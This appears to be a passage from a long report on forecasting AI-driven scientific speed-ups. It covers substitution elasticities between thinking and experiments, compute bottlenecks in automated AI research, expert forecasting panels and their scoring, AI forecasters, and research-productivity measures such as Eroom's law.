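The 13-fold gain also arrives only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, progress averages about seven times today's rate over the ten years, which gives 70 years of progress instead of 100. The aggressive scenario, with ten million times as much effort again, gives about 130 years. In this version, the growth in thinking matters much less than the assumption about how experiments limit its use.

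### Two ways to combine thinking and equipment

The formula with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which a 1% increase in thinking always raises effective research effort by about 0.7%, however little equipment there is. A baker with one oven could therefore progress at any speed by hiring enough people to think about recipes. If thinking rises a millionfold and equipment stays the same, effective effort rises by a factor of about 16,000 (1,000,000^0.7).

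A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") lets the forecaster choose how easily thinking replaces equipment. This is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The formula is

S = (0.7 × C^r + 0.3 × P^r)^(1 ÷ r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

with C and P both set to 1 at the start. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. At σ = 0, thinking and equipment are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

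S = 1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ C + 0.3 ÷ P)

which is Amdahl's law again, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. Unlimited thinking removes the first term, and S can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effective effort after a millionfold rise in thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.7 | 16 times | 17 times |
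| 0.9 | 1,300 times | about 51,000 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 16,000 times | None |
| 2 | 490,000 times | None |

Moving the elasticity from 0.5 to 1 therefore changes the answer nearly 5,000-fold. But with the elasticity at 0.5, increasing thinking a trillionfold instead of a thousandfold barely changes it.

Under the idea production function, a century of progress in a decade would require effective effort to average roughly 240 times its starting level, and somewhat more if it began low and rose later. With fixed equipment, these ceilings are that high only if the elasticity is above about 0.82.

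However, the amount of equipment can also grow. In the CES function, 72 times as much equipment raises the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 3.3 to 240. Automated laboratories and accurate surrogates could supply some of that increase, but only to the extent that their results are as informative as those of today's experiments. If the elasticity is around 0.5, a forecast therefore depends much more on the number of useful experiments than on the number of AI researchers.

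### The weak-links argument

Many economists expect low elasticities because production is like a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. If machines do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes, then

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − share))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where "share" is the automated tasks' share of total costs. With a share of 0.7, this gives the ceilings in the table above.

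Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. If cognitive work that a computer could do accounts for a third of the economy, making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 50% at the same elasticity, or by less than 20% at the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

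They base that choice on studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment. One review of many studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers estimated 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

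This is reasonable evidence about the economy, but it doesn't measure the elasticity between thinking and experiments. Replacing an experiment with a calculation may be easier than replacing steel with planning in a car factory. It could also be harder. For example, no amount of thought reveals whether a drug damages the liver.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. More automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth accelerates slowly. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060.

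Weak links account for only part of the difference from MacAskill and Moorhouse. In the faster of the two simulations, machines initially improve about 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow at least fivefold a year. The simulations also depend on rough data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated over the decades, a measurement they call "heroic".

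Even if computers do most research tasks, people may still be the bottleneck. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), from Conversable Economist, uses Jones's essay to support the prediction in its title. But AI systems increasingly choose hypotheses too, so this bottleneck may not last long. Laboratory work and waiting seem likely to limit progress for longer.

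### AI research as a test case

AI research is a good place to study the elasticity because every experiment is a computation, so the physical input is almost entirely computing power.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought argues that AI systems able to do all AI research could improve their own software, then use the better software to make further improvements, all on the same chips. It expects two main obstacles: fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new model may take months.

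Sceptics think a shortage of computing power would stop the process early. A million AI researchers would soon have far more ideas than they could test, and as good ideas became rarer, each would take more experiments to find. Epoch AI illustrated the objection with an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing. If thinking and computing power start with equal weight, progress could never exceed about six times today's speed. An elasticity of 0.83 would raise the limit to 32 times, and 0.91 to about 1,000.

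In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research:

- Factory studies usually measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.
- The ratio of labour to equipment in these studies often varies only about twofold, so they say little about a millionfold change.
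- The studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.
- More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.
- AI systems could try several routes to better software, and only one has to avoid the shortage of computing power.

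One objection to the point about efficient algorithms is that researchers may need to test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest models, and each test takes more computing power as those models grow. Davidson responds that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of such tests the world could run has fallen.

Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range, computing power has little effect on the early stages but could become a severe limit once thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computation within a year.

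A commenter on Davidson's post points out that the sixfold limit assumes thinking and computing power are in balance today. If a company had today's chips but only one slow researcher, the same formula would imply that adding a billion brilliant colleagues could make progress only a few times faster, which is absurd. Forecasters on both sides therefore need evidence about the starting balance as well as the elasticity.

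Some of Davidson's arguments apply to other sciences, particularly those about reorganising research and designing better experiments. But better software can't make a laboratory's existing incubators hold more cells. If computing power seriously limits AI research, physical experiments are likely to limit biology or chemistry even more. If it doesn't, that would be only weak evidence that physical experiments won't limit those sciences.

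### Why the measurements conflict

The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity produced two opposite results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how each company's ratio of computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. A company that can easily replace people with computing power should shift strongly towards computing as it gets cheaper relative to wages.

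The estimated elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power was 2.58 when the input was total research computing power, so thinking could readily replace computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the input was instead the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

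The two answers differ because a unit of computing power became much cheaper, but the largest models grew even faster, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. This suggests that they were replacing people with computing if it got cheaper, or that they had to keep paying for experiments they couldn't do without if experiments got more expensive.

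The data aren't enough to show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and many of the wages are estimates from sources such as job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research computing power was always a third of training computing power. A different constant ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could make the second estimate badly wrong.

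If the elasticity is above 1, whether software progress becomes explosive depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that progress can become explosive on fixed computing power only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But if ideas did get easier to find, even a constant number of human researchers would eventually set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

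Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that much of the disagreement is about whether discoveries made on small models also work on large ones. If they do, researchers can run many small experiments instead of a few large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help most at large scale, which would make computing power a tighter limit. It also finds that some earlier studies underestimated software progress, which makes an explosion more likely. Laboratories similarly have to find out whether results from tiny wells hold in full-sized equipment.

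### The call for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data. They estimate "returns to research", meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Returns above 1 would make improvement self-sustaining. The estimates for three areas of AI fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. About two-thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on computing power. If computing power stays fixed and the inputs combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, returns fall to a third of the original estimates, which puts all the central estimates below 1.

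They therefore propose experiments on AI research itself. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover, or test systematically whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. However, testing an improvement at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford.

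Cunningham and colleagues suggest some cheaper versions. AI agents could stand in for the extra researchers, or companies could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would add little progress but doubling both would add a lot, the elasticity is probably low.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI research is to speeding itself up without more people or computing power. In their model, this happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many AI tests, makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so the increase works out to 9% per point. Cunningham's group thinks the staff probably overestimated the increase,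 but also expects the productivity gain per point to keep rising.

By autumn 2026, nobody had settled how limits on experimental computing power affect progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models only how AI thinking replaces human thinking and leaves those limits to future research.

### Estimating one technology at a time

In July 2026, Epoch AI recommended forecasting one technology at a time instead of looking for a single elasticity that covers all of research. It argued that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely examined how difficult the technologies are to develop. A nuclear weapon is far harder to develop than an axe, but an economy-wide growth model doesn't account for that difference.

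Engineers have sometimes made such estimates successfully. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could propel a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a network of communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked examples that worked, and that this kind of analysis is better for showing that something is possible than for predicting when it will happen.

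The proposal's new step is to vary the assumptions about AI and see how the estimate changes. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI argues that forecasters can do this kind of analysis without predicting what a superintelligent system would invent, by starting with a billion AI workers who are each as good as a top human expert. If those workers could build the technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, forecasters would at least learn which abilities or equipment were missing.

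Suppose researchers want a battery that survives 1,000 charges. Each full test takes three months, and finding the right chemistry takes eight rounds of testing, each building on the last. The tests alone would take two years, however many AI workers design them. If a two-week test predicted the three-month result well enough, eight rounds would take 16 weeks, and a full test of the winner would bring the total to about seven months. A forecaster can then look for evidence on how well short battery tests predict long ones, which is much easier than estimating the elasticity of substitution for all of science.

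## Asking experts and forecasters, and scoring them

When nobody has measured an input to a model, such as how well a two-week battery test predicts a three-month one, a forecaster can ask people who might know. A panel can also forecast the final outcome directly. The answers depend heavily on who is asked and how, but if the questions are precise, anyone can check the answers later.

### How a forecast is elicited

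*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 339 experts are people policymakers might consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The institute also puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

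Each question comes with background, resolution criteria (the rules for deciding the answer) and usually a starting figure. For a yes-or-no question, panellists give a probability. For a quantity, they give a median, the number they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and often a 25th and a 75th percentile. They also write down their reasons.

The Institute usually reports the median of the panellists' medians. If five people answered 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 90%, the panel's figure would be 25%, although the mean is 36%. The middle half of these answers, from 10% to 50%, shows how much the panellists disagree, but each panellist's own uncertainty has to come from the percentiles they gave. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement and individual uncertainty each account for about half of the total variation, so a chart of best guesses alone leaves out about half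 of it.

### AI-discovered drugs

The second survey, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), was about science. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered it. One question was what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median expert expected 1.6% in 2027 and 5% in 2030. The three groups gave similar answers for those years but differed much more about 2040.

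| Group | Median for 2040 | Middle half of the group's medians | Typical member's own 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25% | 10 to 50% | 10 to 43% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 15 to 70% | 21 to 80% |
| Public | 15% | 7 to 30% | 10 to 23% |

Panellists with high forecasts argued that AI would shorten each cycle of designing and testing a drug, and that simulations might streamline clinical trials. Many expected AI to be a standard tool by 2040. Some added that a few drugs earn most of the money, so one AI-discovered blockbuster could raise the share greatly. Panellists with low forecasts said that approval takes over ten years and that the industry adopts new methods slowly. They also noted that AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in phase 1 trials but only about as well as other drugs in phase 2.

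The timing of trials explains much of the low figure for 2030. "Recently approved" means approved in that year or the year before, and the background material gives an average of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval. A typical drug counted in 2030 therefore entered trials in about 2019, before the AI methods in question existed, while one counted in 2040 would enter trials in about 2029.

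The point about blockbusters is also sound. Suppose 99 ordinary new drugs sell $100 million each and one AI-discovered drug sells $2 billion. That one drug would account for 17% of sales.

But the share of sales doesn't measure how fast medicine advances. If every company used AI by 2040, the share could approach 100% even if regulators still approved about 50 drugs a year, as they did in 2023 and 2024. The survey's question about scientific papers also measures how many scientists use AI rather than how much they discover. The median expert expected 25 to 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to mention AI methods in their abstracts by 2030, up from 2 or 3% in 2022.

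The choice of panel also matters. The experts were computer scientists, economists, AI industry professionals and policy researchers, with no separate group for biologists or drug developers. Compared with the eight biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed, they may know more about where AI is heading but probably know less about what slows down clinical trials.

In a later survey, from June and July 2026, the panel forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference in the near term, because poverty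 and weak health systems keep these deaths high.

The median expert also expected US life expectancy to rise from 79 in 2023 to 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid, or to 85 if it is slow. The 16-year gain under rapid progress is only slightly more than the 13 years gained over the previous 77 years. Life expectancy may get harder to raise as early deaths become rarer, so it is an imperfect measure of medical progress. Still, these experts don't seem to expect even rapid AI progress to bring a century of medical advances within a decade.

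### Trends instead of opinions

Epoch AI's 2025 report on what AI will look like in 2030 extrapolates existing trends, which readers can inspect more easily than a panellist's intuition. But the method assumes that those trends will continue, and someone still has to judge what a higher score on an AI test means for a working scientist. Epoch AI's estimate of a 10 to 20% gain within research tasks depends on that judgement.

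Researchers can also ask people about speed directly. The International AI Safety Report 2026 includes a pilot survey on whether AI could compress six years of AI progress into two, a threefold speed-up. This question is much closer to the century-in-a-decade claim than one about drug sales. But it is about AI research, so the answers don't apply directly to medicine or materials science.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

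LEAP's second survey also covered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, rising to 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040.

AI had settled two of them by November 2026. In September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with the company's model Claude. The next day, the organisations behind the proof checker Lean certified the roughly 17-million-line proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute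 Weighing* (2026).

The panellists' written reasons show who was right and why. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. His timing was nearly right, but a rival company solved the problem first. Many with low forecasts argued that existing kinds of AI could not make the necessary conceptual breakthroughs. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

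Even so, the panel's 10% may score well. LEAP will resolve the question "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) explains that, under the prize rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The Clay Institute therefore can't award a prize for either solution before the autumn of 2028.

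Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, used this rule in his forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a "yes" in 2027 would have required a published solution by the end of 2025. He therefore gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows how much depends on the rule:

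Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and lower scores are better.

| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Score if the answer is "yes" | Score if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Mayland thought a solution by 2030 was much more likely than the median expert did. For 2027, he would score worse than the median expert if LEAP counts the solutions, but better if it waits until the prize rules are met.

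LEAP's 2027 question could resolve either way, because its criteria require the Clay Institute to report a solution, not to award a prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance" but says it has not decided about the prize. If the institute confirmed either proof during 2027, LEAP could reasonably answer "yes". Even the 2030 question could resolve "no", since the only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the solution.

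This makes the 10% hard to interpret. Some panellists probably doubted that AI could solve the problems, and others probably that the Clay Institute would act in time. Two questions would have separated these doubts: whether a proof checker would accept a solution by 2027, and when the institute would recognise it.

### The wider record

One surprise is weak evidence against a panel, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A better test is to score many forecasts together. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would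 have done well.

Todd's forecasts were also too low. He had expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but they reached 94% by September. LEAP's median expert had expected 75% by 2030.

Another group did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025.

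| What they predicted | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on OSWorld, a test of using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
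| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of these people were one newsletter's readers and social media followers, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They predicted test scores fairly well, but their revenue forecast was about half the true figure and their forecast of public concern was three times too high. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. A forecaster can therefore predict AI's abilities well and still be badly wrong about its effects.

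Experts' forecasts of test scores missed again in LEAP's fourth survey, in late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the hardest problems on a programming test by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that figure soon after the survey closed. But two problems account for much of the miss. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which earlier models had together solved three and GPT-5.2 solved five.

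The panellists have since raised their expectations modestly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 of them again rated AI's likely importance by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

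Most of these mistaken forecasts underestimated AI's abilities, but the errors are not independent. Faster progress in AI reasoning raises scores in both mathematics and programming, so a dozen low forecasts may reflect a single mistake.

### Why mathematics is a poor guide to laboratories

The most striking misses concern mathematics, which needs no laboratory work or clinical trials. Misjudging how much AI speeds up thinking has a much smaller effect on forecasts for fields where experiments take up the time. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to make thinking 10 times faster, and it turned out to be 100 times. A mathematics project that consists entirely of thinking would go ten times as fast as the forecaster expected. The laboratory project in the earlier example, where thinking took 60% of the time, would speed up by a factor of 8.5 instead of 5.8, so it would go only about one and a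 half times as fast as expected.

Anyone whose forecast for drugs was low because they thought AI incapable of original ideas should raise it for 2040, since the two solved mathematics problems were the clearest test of that belief and contradicted it. If the forecast was low because trials are slow, the mathematics results give no reason to change it. The results should barely affect the 2030 forecast, because almost every drug that could count towards it was already in trials.

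Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about those effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Much of the disagreement would therefore remain even if forecasts of AI's abilities became more accurate.

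### Questions that went wrong

In its first survey, LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, human-run laboratories still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the moderate one, researchers use automated laboratories to make rapid improvements but no revolutionary inventions. In the rapid one, AI researchers reduce years of research to days, weeks or months.

LEAP asked experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute originally reported as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen. These quantities differ because the average would be 23% even if every expert were certain that only 23% of the panel would choose that scenario. It would also be 23% if every expert saw a 23% chance that the whole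 panel would choose it. The Institute later revised its report and its announcement, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The scenarios also combined too many things. The rapid scenario included prize-winning novels and robots that fix plumbing, so a panellist who expected fast science but clumsy robots had no good option. Someone who wants to know about laboratories should ask about them separately.

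Vague terms cause similar trouble. Under LEAP's rules, a drug is "AI-discovered" if the company's account of how the drug was discovered mentions at least one significant use of AI. Panellists wondered whether older statistical methods would count, and a panel of experts will decide unclear cases. Companies that want to impress investors have a reason to mention AI, while those protecting trade secrets may leave it out. The measured share of AI-discovered drugs could therefore change even if companies keep finding drugs the same way.

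Forecasters can find it hard to score even their own predictions. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of theorems, she concluded that she had been wrong, but then found the outcome more ambiguous than she had assumed.

Incentives can also distort forecasts. Mayland was pleased to find the Clay Institute's two-year rule because it let him give a probability near zero, which would improve his score. A scoring system should reward this if the aim is to predict how a question will be resolved, but such a forecast is little evidence of AI's ability to do mathematics. Panellists have less reason to work hard on questions about 2040 because nobody will receive a score for many years. Company leaders may have better information than anyone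 else, but their forecasts also help them attract money and staff. Mayland says the biggest influence on his Millennium Prize forecast was deciding how seriously to take Hassabis.

### AI models as forecasters of science

If AI models could predict scientific advances well, forecasters could ask them thousands of questions at little cost. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), using 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in fields including biology, medicine and AI. They wrote up to four kinds of question about each advance: whether it would happen, which of four approaches would achieve it, how the model would achieve it, and when it would become public.

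Six models answered the questions, the newest of them OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On advances made after each model's training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But all six were close to chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. They were right 45 to 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The methods they proposed themselves seldom resembled the ones that later worked. They also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of six and a half months for GPT-5.4 and over two years for the older GPT-4o.

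The yes-or-no result may be weaker evidence about forecasting than it seems. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. The false versions of each claim often differed from the true one in a small technical detail, so some of the difficulty probably came from the wording.

The models' dates were also late partly because the test included only advances that had already happened. Suppose ten advances will arrive over the next ten years, one a year, and a forecaster who can't tell which will come first dates them all to the middle of the period. Over the full ten years, the errors average zero. But a researcher who checks after two years sees only the two earliest advances, and the forecaster looks about four years late on both. A fair test of timing would also include advances that the models had expected by the date of the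 test but that had not happened.

Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background information. The people were right on 73% of the yes-or-no questions and GPT-4o on 52.5%, which suggests the questions could be answered. But GPT-4o was one of the oldest models in the test. The people also answered after many of the advances had happened, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised.

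Newer AI systems do much better on other subjects. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Developers can test such systems on past events, correct their mistakes and try again. That works well for questions that resolve within months, like those in the competition, but far fewer past cases show how a new technology changes a field of science over ten years.

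## Testing the forecasts against research productivity

If AI is already speeding up science, research productivity should be rising somewhere. But most of the figures that companies and researchers publish measure research activity, and the history of drug discovery shows how far activity and progress can diverge.

### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three colleagues counted the new drugs that US regulators had approved for each billion dollars of research spending. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. They named the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

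Drug discovery tools improved enormously over the same period. Besides the roughly 800-fold gain in molecules made per chemist, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. The hours needed to calculate a protein's structure from X-ray data fell at least a thousandfold. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s. Anyone who had known about these gains in advance would have expected new drugs to become much cheaper.

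Scannell and his colleagues proposed four main causes.

| Proposed cause | What happened | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| "Better than the Beatles" | New drugs had to beat good older ones that had become cheap | Nothing in AI itself, because AI's successes also raise the bar |
| Cautious regulators | Each safety scandal added requirements for later drugs | Trials that give more evidence per patient |
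| Throwing money at research | Companies added staff and projects to keep up with rivals | AI doing the work of staff, unless companies spend the savings on more projects |
| Faith in brute force | Companies screened huge libraries against single proteins, which often predicted patients' results poorly | Tests and models with higher predictive validity |

Scannell and Bosley later developed the last of these into their model of validity against throughput.

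The decline stopped in about 2010, according to *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020). US regulators approved 21 new drugs that year, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Part of the improvement came from genetics, which helped companies choose better targets. Companies also moved towards rare diseases and cancers, where trials are often smaller and regulators more flexible. Cheap sequencing had made much of the genetic evidence possible, so some of the gain in throughput may have led to more new drugs after all, but decades later.

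How far this applies to AI depends on what AI improves. The tools of the 1990s mostly produced more candidates, whereas AI could also help companies choose among them and plan better trials. The decline might also have been steeper without those earlier tools. Eroom's law is therefore weak evidence that AI will fail to help, but strong evidence against expecting a thousandfold gain in one step of drug discovery to produce anything like a thousandfold gain in drugs.

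### Ranking the measures

The table orders six measures from the furthest from what matters to the closest. The times are rough estimates.

| Measure | How it can mislead | When it would show a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments run | Rises with the budget, or when researchers run smaller experiments | Within weeks |
| Hours saved | People misjudge their own time, and checking uses up some of the saving | Within months |
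| Papers | Writing gets easier even if discovery doesn't | One to three years |
| Validated candidates | Many fail at a later stage | Days in mathematics, years in biology |
| Approved products | Standards for approval change, and there are few products to count | Months for software, over ten years for most drugs |
| Economy-wide productivity | Everything else in the economy affects it too | Over ten years |

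Economy-wide productivity comes last because it covers every use of new technology, but it mostly leaves out the value of longer and healthier lives. The number of approved drugs and patient survival rates are better measures for a forecast about medicine.

The measures closest to what matters are also the slowest:

years until a speed-up is clear = delay before the outcome + years of data needed to rule out chance

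Suppose regulators approve 50 drugs a year on average, and the number varies by chance, typically by about seven. If AI raised the average to 60, analysts would need about five years of approvals from before the rise and five from after it to be reasonably sure of the change. A doubling to 100 would be clear in one year. But a typical drug that enters human trials in late 2026 will not receive approval until about 2037, so the 20% rise would become clear only in the early 2040s.

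### Hours saved

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They also analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. For a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work in about 33 hours, or about 1.2 times as fast.

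That is already close to the top of the 10 to 20% gain that Epoch AI predicted for 2030, if the scientists estimated their time savings correctly. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what AI produces. If someone's reported seven hours of savings leave out this checking, and it takes a quarter of them, the real saving is 5.25 hours and the speed-up is 1.15.

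People can also be wrong about whether AI saves them time at all. In 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust self-reported hours.

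In the Codreanu survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint. The share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

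Science can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. With AI it thinks of 15 and tests 12. Its backlog grows by three a month, although it tests 20% more than before. The backlog would be bad news only if the extra hypotheses were poor ones, or if choosing among them took time away from testing. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, but suspects many are worth testing.

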